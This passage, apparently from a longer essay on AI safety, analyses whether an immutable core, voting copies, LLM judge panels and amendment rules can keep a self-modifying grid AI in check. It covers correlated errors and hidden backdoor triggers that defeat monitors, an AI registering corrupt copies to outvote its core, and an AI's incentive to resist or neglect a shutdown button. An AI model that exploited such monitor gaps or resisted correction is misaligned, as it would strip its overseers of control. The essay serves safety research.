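A core that grows like this has a fixed program but not fixed hardware. Someone or something has to build the new computers, copy the program onto them and connect them, and these tasks lie outside the part that people inspected at launch. The program also needs a way to recognise new members, since three votes are a majority of five copies but not of seven. Anyone who controls the list of members can therefore control the core. If the grid AI could register six corrupt copies, they would outvote the original five, even though the originals were unchanged.

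### Do separately made checkers fail separately?

Identical copies share every bug, so they all make the same mistake on the same input. Engineers have tried to avoid this with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system chooses an output by vote.

The classic test is Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million random inputs. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describes the individual versions as extremely reliable. But several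 versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracies in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

This can happen even if programmers don't copy from one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each version has a 50% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. The true figure is 1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25%, which is a hundred times higher.

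In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The failures clustered in a few kinds of bug, many of them in difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

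Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues reasonably take this as support for N-version programming as an engineering strategy. But their figure of 115 implies that a group of three with independent failures would have failed on about 0.3 inputs on average. Voting made the programs three times as reliable, when independence would have made them about a thousand times as reliable. A threefold improvement is useful to a company that wants fewer crashes, but a safety argument that multiplied the programs' failure rates together would greatly overestimate their reliability.

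In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) also found that, across 224 programming problems, groups of three and five versions achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The figure was below 30% when the same model had written all the versions.

A controller may also have to judge things that no short program can check, and designers might then want a panel of language models. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a panel less useful as a check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong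 answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they had different makers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

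Better models may not make better panels. Each member gets more questions right, but its remaining errors are more likely to be ones that the other members share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the overlap into a number. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so even a million such judges would be worth less than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in about one case in eleven.

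Some of those errors may not be real errors, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagree about many of the sentences. But Kohli found that this disagreement accounted for only a small part of the shortfall, and a different task, choosing the better of two replies, also gave about two effective votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer, so voting couldn't recover the right answers that other models gave.

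Looking for contradictions in the models' answers doesn't fully solve this either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a self-consistent shared error produces no contradictions.

### A hundred layers and a hundred shards

Dakara's proposals rely heavily on redundancy. Evolution could get through the 100 layers that protect the AI's values only by corrupting them all at once, because the intact layers would report any corrupted one for replacement. If 100 aren't enough, Dakara suggests 1,000 or 10,000.

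A hundred copies give far more protection against independent physical faults than anyone needs. If each copy fails with probability 0.001 an hour, the chance of losing the majority in a given hour is about 10⁻¹²¹. But no real system is that reliable, because something will have a better chance than that of disabling all the copies together. Suppose each layer of checking misses 10% of errors independently, but one error in a thousand gets past every layer because they share a blind spot. The overall miss rate is then about 0.2% with three layers and 0.1% with either 100 or 10,000, so the effort of adding more layers would be better spent on finding the blind spot.

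Dakara argues that evolution is slow and would rarely corrupt many layers at once. This argument holds up well if the corruption is blind. It is weaker if some part of the AI is searching for a way through, since whatever defeats one layer will defeat every identical layer at the same time. Dakara rightly proposes making the monitors different from one another, but the experiments with programmers and language models suggest that this adds less independence than one would hope.

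Dakara says the voting monitors fail only if half of them malfunction together. This is true if every monitor sees the same votes. If faulty monitors can send conflicting, unsigned messages, 100 monitors can tolerate only 33 faults, because tolerating m faults takes at least 3m + 1 monitors. The original algorithm of Lamport and colleagues would also need about 10⁶⁵ messages for 100 monitors to agree, though later algorithms need far fewer. Unforgeable signatures would restore Dakara's figure of half.

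In one design, the AI consists of 100 "shards" in one body and can act only if all of them agree. Only one shard receives new information, and it then proposes what to do. If it proposes turning the universe into paperclips, for example, the other 99 conclude that it is corrupted, delete it and replace it.

Requiring unanimity is sensible when a wrong approval could kill everyone and a wrong refusal only causes delay, because a single sound shard is enough to stop a disaster. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which studied votes from 28 language models, similarly sets the number of votes required according to how harmful each kind of mistake is and how far the errors overlap. But unanimity can also block most good proposals. If each of the 100 shards independently refuses 1% of good proposals, all 100 approve a good proposal only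 37% of the time. Shared errors would raise that figure, since the shards would tend to refuse the same good proposals, but the shards would also tend to approve the same bad ones.

The shards are likely to share errors, since they start as parts of the same AI. If their errors were only as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, 100 shards would be equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. That figure comes from 2025 language models on a language task, so it may not carry over to a superintelligence, but the parts of a single system would probably be more alike than models from seven different families.

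While one shard learns, the other 99 serve as a temporary immutable core, which protects the AI against a lesson that corrupts its values. But they can't distinguish a corrupted shard from one that has discovered a mistake they all share, and they would delete both. If they never learn what the first shard knows, they will have to judge more and more proposals they don't understand. If they do learn it, a harmful lesson will affect them all, and the vote will no longer protect against it.

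### Can error-correcting codes stop evolution?

A commenter in another forum discussion of substrate-needs convergence argued that copying can be accurate enough to prevent evolution altogether. Natural selection needs variation, which noise creates whenever a machine stores or copies information. But error-correcting codes can make the chance of an uncorrected error as small as we like over any finite period.

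A calculation for the core supports this. Suppose its program has a million bits and each bit flips with probability 10⁻⁹ an hour, so that a copy picks up an error about once in a thousand hours, as in the earlier example. If five copies vote on each bit, an error survives only if the same bit flips in at least three of them in the same hour. The probability of that is 10⁻²⁶ an hour for each bit and 10⁻²⁰ for the whole program. Over a trillion hours, the chance of even one lasting mutation from independent flips is about one in 100 million, which is too low for evolution to do much.

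A defender of the theory replied that noise in storage isn't the only source of variation. An AI that learns changes its own code, and one that maintains its own hardware changes how its parts fit together. The defender also asked whether the near-perfect correction of single bits carries over to higher levels, such as detecting a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one).

An error-correcting code can only restore a message to what it was when somebody encoded it. That is what an immutable core needs, but the grid AI's new forecasting module has no earlier version that counts as correct, and its differences from the old module are the reason for installing it. If the module favours its own growth over the hospitals' power supply, the code will preserve that tendency as accurately as everything else in the module. The core can therefore keep itself from evolving, but to stop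 the AI's other parts from evolving, it has to use its reference to recognise which changes are harmful.

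## Errors that no vote among copies can detect

Suppose the grid AI proposes a new fuel additive for the region's power stations. The core checks such proposals with a harm index, which estimates how many people the stations' pollution will kill each year, and blocks any that would push the estimate above 100. The engineers who wrote the index included the three pollutants they knew to be dangerous.

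| Pollutant | Deaths a year now | Deaths a year with the additive |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 30 | 30 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 20 | 20 |
| Soot | 40 | 10 |
| **Harm index** | **90** | **60** |
| New compound, not in the index | 0 | 400 |

The additive removes most of the soot but produces a compound that nobody has studied. All five copies of the core calculate 60 and approve the proposal, and 370 more people die each year than before.

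Voting corrects copies that depart from the design, but here every copy follows the design and the design is wrong. The unanimous vote is therefore no evidence that the index is complete. If each copy has a 0.001 chance of a fault, all five work correctly 99.5% of the time, whether or not the index leaves something out. Someone who put the chance of a dangerous omission at 20% before the vote should still put it at 20% afterward. If a technician loaded a correction into one copy, the vote would undo it.

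People have made this kind of mistake without any AI. Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s partly because they don't burn and aren't poisonous. Nobody was checking for damage to the ozone layer, and chemists didn't recognize the danger until 1974.

The engineers could instead have told the core to count deaths directly. It would then respond to a harmful compound nobody had thought of, but only if the extra deaths stood out from normal variation. In a region of ten million people, about 100,000 die every year. Chance alone moves that number by about 300, and a bad flu season can move it by thousands, so 370 extra deaths would be hard to spot. Trying the additive at one power station first would limit the damage, but only a long trial would reveal a slow poison such as asbestos, which usually takes decades to cause cancer.

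Ellen describes a similar difficulty with new code. An inspector can't observe all the code's effects without running it alongside everything it will interact with. By the time the inspector measures a harmful effect, that effect may already have spread.

### From flipped bits to an automated economy

Ellen and Landry argue that errors get harder to define as we move from a machine's memory to its effects on the world. In a forum exchange, Ellen goes through the levels roughly as follows, though most of the examples here are new.

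| Level | Example of an error | How people recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | A limit of 50.2 becomes 58.2 | The other copies still have 50.2 |
| Messages | A faulty wire garbles an order | The numbers no longer match a checksum, such as their total, that the sender attached |
| Software | A Trojan horse arrives with an update | A scanner finds code from a list of known malware |
| Neural network | The network labels a failing transformer healthy | Somebody inspects the transformer |
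| Automated economy | Thousands of machines together cause a harm nobody planned | People agree on what counts as harm and trace the cause |

Tools that detect errors at one level are little help at the next. A checksum can show that a file arrived undamaged, but not that the file is free of malware, and a malware scanner can't tell whether a transformer is about to fail. Ellen also cites a cryptographic result showing that someone who controls how a neural network is trained can plant a hidden trigger in it, and that even an inspector with full access to the network may have no feasible way to find an input that sets it off. Five copies of that network would all contain the trigger, so a vote among them wouldn't detect it.

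This is a good argument against inferring from the reliability of error-correcting codes that an AI's behaviour will be just as reliable, but a weaker argument that people can't correct high-level errors at all. Some errors at the bottom of the table are easy to recognise, since everyone in a blacked-out city knows the grid has failed. People also correct errors in software and economies with tools quite unlike checksums, including audits, product recalls and lawsuits. These tools are slower and less reliable than a vote on bits, but anyone arguing that correction is impossible would have to show that they fail too.

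### The missing bolts

Landry's example is the panel filling an unused doorway that blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight in January 2024. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Factory workers had removed the panel without making the required record, so nobody knew to inspect the work. A hundred inspectors relying on the same records would all have missed the missing bolts.

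Landry concludes that control fails where nobody thought to look, often at a different level of description from the one people are controlling. One cause he imagines is a worker's bad conversation with his girlfriend, and he asks sarcastically whether Boeing should try to control the girlfriends too.

He accepts that control procedures usually work, and that more intelligence usually improves them. But he thinks AI differs from every earlier engineering problem. Aircraft engineers discover more of the relevant factors with each accident, so fewer remain unknown. A superintelligence keeps learning and changing, so he says nobody can ever assume that the number of unknown factors will fall.

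The critic who pointed to people's low failure rates accepts that some errors are almost inevitable, but argues that small ones don't have to build up into a failure because they can cancel out with enough spare capacity and backups.

The Boeing case supports the critic about as well as it supports Landry, because the original controls failed but the wider system detected and corrected the fault. The regulator grounded similar aircraft, and airlines found loose bolts on some of them and tightened them. Nobody died, although Landry rightly points out that someone could have been sitting next to the panel.

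Ellen agrees that engineers achieve very low failure rates, for example by using backups in aircraft, but points out that an aircraft's code isn't constantly changing. He asks whether the same methods would work for machinery that rewrites its software and rebuilds its hardware. The question is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the methods would fail.

Petillo adds a better reason for doubt. People who damage their surroundings eventually suffer for it, which gives them a reason to stop, but a self-sufficient machine could poison the air without harming itself. The machines would soon investigate the new compound in the harm index if it corroded computer chips, but if it damages only lungs, they will notice only if somebody has told them to monitor lungs.

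### Side effects that help machines last

So far, the undetected errors could have been random. Substrate-needs convergence is the stronger claim that selection will favour some of them. *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that some effects a controller can't constrain help maintain or copy the components that caused them, and that the conditions that suit those components are toxic to people.

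Selection needs little to start. According to *Evolving AI* (2026), a simulation of evolution needs only code that competes for something, mutates at random and reproduces. In the physical world, the competition could be for replacement parts.

Suppose the grid's machines order their own spare parts, and the purchasing software favours whichever pump breaks down least. One pump in a thousand has a seal that leaks a vapour. The vapour keeps the pump's electrical contacts clean, so it lasts longer, but it also poisons people. The harm index leaves it out. If the ratio of leaky pumps to sound ones grows by 10% a year, then after t years it is about

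0.001 × 1.1ᵗ

Half the pumps leak after 73 years, and almost 99% after 120. The pumps have no goals, and the purchasing software works as its designers intended. Ellen and Landry expect many processes like this to run at once over the centuries, through parts, programs and the ways they are connected.

Ellen's post *The Control Problem* treats error correction as a narrower form of selection and asks whether it can counteract the selection for harmful behaviour. This framing is useful because it turns the dispute into a comparison of two rates.

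### How much does a controller have to catch?

Suppose inspectors find and scrap 10% of the leaky pumps each year. Each year the ratio now changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it shrinks by 1% even though the inspectors miss 90% of the leaky pumps. A controller doesn't have to find every error, as long as it removes harmful variants faster than their advantage spreads them.

But suppose that one leaky pump in a hundred gives off a slightly different vapour that the inspectors' sensors can't detect. These pumps start as one in 100,000 of all pumps, but their share grows by about 10% a year, however well the inspectors deal with the others. After about 121 years, they make up half of all pumps. Insects become resistant to a pesticide in the same way. This is the strongest case for the selection claim, because here a partly effective controller only determines which harmful variant spreads.

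*Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (Remmelt, 2025), which Ellen wrote under his forum name, explains why he expects such gaps. Selection works through all the physical interactions between an AI's components and their surroundings, while a controller works only through its computations. Ellen concludes that the controller can deal with only a small part of what selection acts on.

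That is probably true, but it doesn't settle much by itself. A thermostat can keep a room warm without controlling any one of its roughly 10²⁷ air molecules because it measures temperature, which is what its owner cares about. Inspectors could likewise measure the health of people who live near the pumps, which would reveal any vapour that made them ill, even one missing from every list. The selection claim holds only if harmful variants also escape this measurement, or do irreversible damage before it detects them.

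Ellen also has his own regress argument, which is that tracking the side effects of one piece of code takes several other pieces, and these have side effects that need tracking too. If every component needs two monitors, 1,000 components need 2,000 monitors, which need another 4,000, and so on. But if one monitor can cover ten components, 1,000 components need only 100 monitors, 10 monitors of those, and one more at the top, which nothing monitors. Ellen means every microscopic side effect, and for those he may well be right that monitoring takes more resources than the thing it monitors. One vapour sensor, however, can cover a whole hall of pumps. The number of monitors needed therefore depends on which effects matter, and the engineers in the additive example didn't know which ones did.

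The critics also argue that deliberate engineering works much faster than selection. Ellen replies that selection is more thorough. People designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, he says, but a camera doesn't heal or clean itself. The comparison is fair, but stopping a harmful variant may be much easier than designing an eye. Vaccination wiped out smallpox even though the virus had evolved for a very long time and nobody could have listed all its effects on the world. But deliberate control doesn't always beat selection, and bacteria keep evolving resistance to new antibiotics.

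Dakara points to human birth rates. Selection favours people who have more children, yet birth rates have fallen because people have other things they want to do. This shows that a species with goals of its own can act against selection for a while, but a few generations are too short a time in evolutionary terms to show how long this can last.

### Leake's robust successor

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, agrees that containing an increasingly intelligent AI would probably fail, but hopes to build one that wants good outcomes and remains safe without containment. Such an AI, if sufficiently capable, would recognise the danger of selection and choose a policy that avoided it. Conditions on Earth would then depend on its decisions, and selection would have little influence.

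To explain how it could stay that way, Leake describes two AIs. The first, AI₀, only designs a successor, AI₁. It can do this with limited information about the world and without interacting with it, which prevents the world from corrupting it. AI₀ gives AI₁ enough error correction that its copies suffer almost no corruption before the end of the universe. AI₁ then takes control of the world and prevents selection from taking hold.

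Ellen objects that Leake credits error-correcting codes with a "magical quality" across levels of description. He adds that he could just as well insist on dividing by zero, and that the burden of proof is on Leake. In his view, AI₁ would still have to act in a world more complex than itself, so it would need feedback to keep its model accurate.

Ellen is right that the codes can keep AI₁'s program the same for as long as anyone likes, but they can't make it good. If AI₀ leaves the new compound out of AI₁'s harm index, every copy of AI₁ will have the same incomplete index.

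But Leake's proposal doesn't rely only on codes. AI₁ could have a fixed goal, such as keeping people healthy, and still learn new facts about chemistry and medicine. Once it discovered that the compound was dangerous, it would add it to its index. The engineers' core can't do this because its index is a fixed list. The important question is whether AI₁ can keep learning about the world without changing what "keeping people healthy" means to it. Leake assumes that a good enough designer could achieve this and Ellen assumes that nobody could, but neither gives a proof.

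The researcher Carl Shulman makes a more modest claim. He once proposed space probes that would colonise distant galaxies before creating welfare, and argued that error correction could preserve their instructions along the way. When Ellen challenged this, Shulman replied that error-correcting codes don't cover every change an AI might learn, but they do keep the original program available for eons so that it can evaluate later changes.

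Landry compares the original instruction to one person trying to command an auditorium of 100,000 people who are all shouting. The shouting would be a serious problem if the instruction were only one influence among many, but it doesn't matter if every change has to pass through a gate that the original program controls. The gate still needs a standard that covers changes nobody has seen before, and the harm index shows how such a standard can go wrong.

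A later reply to Ellen lists several other ways to avoid the problem. The AI could rebuild itself from biological material, keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets, or copy whatever has allowed eight billion uncoordinated humans to survive so far. If none of these worked, it could spend well under 500 years improving the world, warn people about the danger and then shut itself down. The reply points out that one workable option is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

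Ellen answers that an AI made of living tissue would no longer be artificial, and he doubts that it would have the same abilities. This seems to accept that such an AI would escape the theory. He replies that the proposal about other planets assumes the AI stays aligned, which is the point in dispute. Petillo objects that a shutdown may come too late in practice. Once an AI has spread across the world, trying to switch everything off favours the components that are hardest to switch off.

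Each side tells the other to prove its case, and each has a point, because they are defending different conclusions. Anyone who wants to build such an AI should have to show that it is safe enough, and listing possible ways around the regress objection doesn't show that. But anyone who claims that no AI could ever be safe has to rule out every way around the objection, including those nobody has thought of yet.

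### What a proof would have to show

Another commenter told Ellen that whether an intelligent system can manage its own evolution seems to depend on the system and on the world. We can easily imagine simple worlds where it can, so a proof that it can't in ours has to identify what makes ours different. Ellen answered that anyone who disagrees should first show that the forces of selection are simple enough for a machine to model. This gets the burden of proof wrong, because the question is open if nobody knows whether the forces are that simple.

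In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry argues that every step of the control loop, from knowing an AI's inputs to constraining its behaviour, runs into an insurmountable barrier. But he mostly argues that we can't *always* carry out these steps, or can't carry them out completely. By that standard, a thermostat faces most of the same barriers, since its sensor can fail and its model of the room is crude. To show that we can't control AI well enough, he also needs to establish how often control would fail and how much harm would follow.

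*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a proposal for a research project that Ellen leads, acknowledges that nobody had turned Landry's reasoning into a mathematical theorem, though he had worked it out in computer programs and a precise language of his own. Explaining the model to Anders Sandberg, a researcher who helped develop it, took eight hours of conversation.

Sandberg proposes representing the AI and its controller as functions that turn strings of bits into other strings. The functions vary in how many elementary operations they need and in how "hashy" they are, meaning how thoroughly they mix information. The aim would be to find limits on any test a controller could use to keep the AI's output within bounds.

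Two extreme cases show why mixing matters. Suppose a building has 80 rooms, each with its own heater. A controller can get every room right by adjusting the heaters one at a time. Now suppose every heater affects every room in a scrambled way, as in a cryptographic hash function, where changing one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the output. If each room is either right or wrong, the controller can do no better than try settings at random, and needs about 2⁸⁰ attempts on average to get all 80 rooms right. At a billion attempts a second, this would take 38 million years.

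With 20 scrambled rooms, it would take about a thousandth of a second. So the result depends on how much the AI's effects behave like a hash function and on how many separate conditions people need to survive. The real world is between the two extremes. Temperature and air pressure usually respond smoothly to small changes, but the weather three weeks from now doesn't.

Even a theorem about hashy functions would establish only part of the selection claim. A full proof would have to show four things:

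- Harmful variants keep arising, whatever the controller blocks. A proof that covers only controllers with a fixed list of harms would leave out those that learn or that measure human health directly.
- Some of these variants have an advantage greater than any penalty the controller can impose. In the pump example, an annual scrapping rate of 10% was enough to reverse the spread.
- The advantage goes with harm to people. It isn't enough that machines *can* work in conditions that would kill us. Selection has to push the environment towards such conditions, even if people or an aligned AI decide which machines to copy.
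- All this happens within the few hundred years that Ellen and Landry have in mind.

The project left the third of these for later. Its planned first paper would explain why a controller can't prevent every lethal outcome, and a proof that selection leads to human extinction was "next work". The reading list of the *Limits to Control Workshop* lists a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming.

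Biologists and philosophers have since taken up the related question of AI systems that copy themselves and pass on their traits. In *Is evolvable AI a threat?*, the blogger prior probability points to two 2026 articles on the subject in the journal *PNAS*. Victor Müller and colleagues warn of a new major transition in evolution. Maarten Boudry replies that such AI is "domesticated, not feral" and so not yet a Darwinian threat.

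The comparison with domestic animals fits the pump example well. Farmers have bred cows for thousands of years without the cows becoming dangerous to humanity, because farmers decide which cows breed and can see the traits they care about. The purchasing software also selects which pumps to reorder, but based only on breakdowns. A farmer who chose cows by milk yield alone might end up with sick cows but, unlike the software, could see that they were sick.

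## Letting the core be corrected

Suppose that in 2034 epidemiologists discover that the grid's new fuel additive damages people's lungs, and the engineers want to add it to the core's harm index. If the core is immutable, they can't, and it will keep approving the additive for as long as it runs. If the core accepts amendments, it needs a mechanism to distinguish good ones from bad ones, because a request to list the additive and a request to delete soot have the same form. That mechanism can also err and need correcting, so the regress starts again.

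Some made-up numbers show that neither an immutable core nor an amendable one is obviously better. Suppose an immutable core has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous omission. An amendable core's omissions can be repaired, but suppose it is amended once a year and each amendment has a 1% chance of doing serious damage. After 20 years, the chance of at least one damaging amendment is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), and it keeps rising. A later amendment can usually undo a bad one, unless the bad one damaged the amendment procedure. That procedure therefore needs the most protection, and one way to protect it is to make it the only fixed part of the core.

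### A fixed rule for amendments

Suppose five people hold cryptographic keys, and the core accepts any amendment that at least four of them sign. Can four of them also change the signing rule?

The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that the supreme amendment clause of a constitution can't authorise its own replacement. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets the argument out as a deduction, which looks like this for the core:

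1. An amendment is valid if and only if four keyholders sign it.
2. Four keyholders have signed an amendment to this rule.
3. So the amendment is valid, and from now on an amendment is valid if and only if the regulator signs it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which can't happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. If a new rule's authority must be deduced from the old rule, this new rule has none. Ross inferred that nobody can lawfully amend a supreme amendment clause at all.

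Suber doesn't think it is enough to reply that the two rules apply at different times, because the new rule still has to get its authority from the old one, and the deduction that passes on that authority contains both rules. He accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it matters in law. By his count, 47 American states have amended their amendment clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes. Suber holds that law is whatever people accept as law, and people accept these amendments.

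The reply about time works better for a machine. A computer can carry out x = x + 1 as an instruction to add one to a stored number, even though it is a contradiction as an equation. Likewise, the core can check the signatures against its stored rule and then replace that rule with the new one, without deducing anything.

But the program that reads and overwrites the stored rule isn't part of that rule, and it stays the same throughout. Ross's solution has the same structure. He supposed that a higher rule behind the constitution requires everyone to obey the present amending authority until it names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, calls this an invisible, immutable amendment clause. The regress now applies to this higher rule, which can also be badly designed. It gives no protection if the present authority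 names a foolish successor or the grid AI.

The designers also have to decide whether the keyholders' power covers itself. Suber borrows the distinction between self-embracing and continuing powers from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If the power is self-embracing, the keyholders can permanently limit it or give it away, so four of them could hand the core to one person forever or freeze it with all its mistakes. A continuing power prevents both outcomes because the keyholders can change everything except the power itself, but the core could still become immutable by accident. Suppose the fixed rule requires four of the original five keys and each key has a 2% chance of being lost each year. After 30 years, there is about a 75% chance that fewer than four keys are left and nobody can change the core. Letting the keyholders appoint replacements solves this, but then they could gradually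 give all five keys to one person.

A clause that forbids changes to the signing rule also has to protect itself. Otherwise, the keyholders can repeal the clause and then change the rule. In *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, Suber closes this gap with a sentence that forbids amending both the rule and the sentence itself. In a machine, the protection also has to cover the code that enforces it.

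A fixed rule can still handle many amendments if it sets stricter requirements where a mistake would do more harm. Adding a pollutant to the harm index can only make the core refuse more proposals, while deleting one makes it approve more. The rule might therefore let any two keyholders add a pollutant at once but require all five, and a year's delay, to delete one. The engineers could then deal with the new compound in an afternoon. However, refusing isn't always safe for a power grid, and two malicious keyholders could cause a blackout by attributing a thousand deaths a year to water vapour. Many amendments, such as a new formula for estimating deaths from soot, also fit neither category, so somebody or something has to judge whether they are improvements.

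### A core that approves its own successor

The core might do the judging itself. It already checks proofs about the AI's upgrades, so it could replace itself whenever somebody gave it a proof that the new core was safe. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes this difficult.

Let S be a formal proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only when S can already prove the statement P. So S can confirm that its proofs are reliable only for statements it can already prove.

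The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If S proves L, then P is true."

1. Assume that S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true".
2. If S proved L, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is simple arithmetic. L states that P follows from this, so S would prove P. S can go through this reasoning too, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. Putting the first two steps together, S proves "if S proves L, then P is true". But this sentence is L, so S has proved L.
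4. S can now prove that it has proved L, and P follows.

If P is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why this is a problem for machines that replace themselves. Suppose the core approves a proposal only if S proves it safe, and an engineer offers it a faster successor that works in the same way, with the same S. The core can't check every proposal the successor will ever see. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says any theory of trust in a successor must allow for this, since an agent usually can't predict exactly what its successor will do. The core therefore needs a general argument that the successor approves only what S proves safe, and that whatever S proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, if S could prove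 the second part for every proposal, it would also prove every proposal safe, including the poisonous ones. So the core can't approve the successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

Letting the core trust its own proof system also causes trouble. According to *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, naive approaches in one formal model either block obviously safe rewrites or let an agent postpone an important task for ever. For example, the core might have to run a safety test at some point, on any day it likes. Monday's core reasons that if it doesn't run the test, Tuesday's core will either run it or make sure that a later one does. It trusts Tuesday's core, so it concludes that the test will happen and does something else. Tuesday's core reasons in the same way about Wednesday's, and so on. Every core has a proof that the test will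 happen, but as in the endless chain of borrowed sugar, each relies on the next and none ever runs it.

One of several partial solutions is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. The first system, S₁₀₀, includes the assumption that S₉₉ is sound, S₉₉ includes the same assumption about S₉₈, and so on down to S₀. A core that uses S₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉₉, but after 100 replacements no weaker system is left. An AI that rewrites itself every day would run out of systems in just over three months. A core that is replaced every ten years would take a thousand years to run out, so this limit may be quite mild for a core that rarely changes. People would still have to accept all 100 assumptions at the start.

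The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* adds the condition that the successor can't lose a game in fewer steps than the program it replaces. An exact copy meets this condition, so the program can accept itself. But the argument that it never loses assumes that ordinary arithmetic is sound, which the program doesn't have to prove. The assumption is reasonable, but it means that trust in the program still depends on something outside it.

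Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only needs to think its successor is probably right. Demski and colleagues build on this. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, and a property "tiles" if such trust preserves it from one version of the agent to the next.

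Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, meaning what it will do in every possible situation. They assume that only its outward behaviour affects how well things go. The agent then never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could achieve the same result by behaving as the rewritten version would. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no powerful agent could work out its whole policy in one go. In a second theorem, the agent decides one situation at a time, but they have to assume that its decisions fit together well. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones.

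*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if the agent is slightly wrong about its own future choices. The theorem's guarantee weakens by the size of the error. If the agent could misjudge the value of those choices by up to 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that it won't prefer a rewrite by more than 0.01. To rule out such rewrites, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

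Even a complete solution to the successor problem wouldn't help the people breathing the new compound. Tiling would preserve the gap in the harm index along with everything else, and the core would have no wish to fill it. The core would in effect be immutable, and this might be worse than sealing it, because an agent that doesn't want to change may try to stop people from changing it.

### Correction by people

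In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though agents with goals normally have a reason to resist. Such an AI should at least tolerate attempts to alter it or switch it off, and shouldn't deceive or manipulate the people making them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they have broken. When it modifies itself or builds new systems, it should preserve people's ability to correct it.

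The small box on the grid's cable has no goals, so it won't resist being changed. Corrigibility matters for cores that are agents, like Leake's AI₁, and for the grid AI, which might try to influence the people who hold the keys to the box.

The reason to resist is easy to see with numbers. Suppose the AI gets 100 points for running the grid well all year and 10 for shutting down safely when somebody presses a button. Every press costs it 90 points, so it has a reason to prevent one. If shutting down were worth 200 points instead, it would have a reason to provoke one. Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues analysed, sets the balance exactly, by paying the AI 90 points of compensation when somebody presses the button. If p is the probability of a press, its expected score is

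(1 − p) × 100 + p × (10 + 90) = 100

The p drops out, so the AI gains nothing by preventing a press or causing one.

But the AI also gains nothing from having a working button. If maintaining the wire to the button lowers the AI's yearly score from 100 to 99, the AI lets the wire fail. It has no reason to build the button into new subsystems if leaving it out raises its score even slightly. In effect, the AI plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Designers could add a reward for maintaining the button, but they would have to specify everything that counts as maintenance, including in machines that don't exist yet. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, even for this very simple case.

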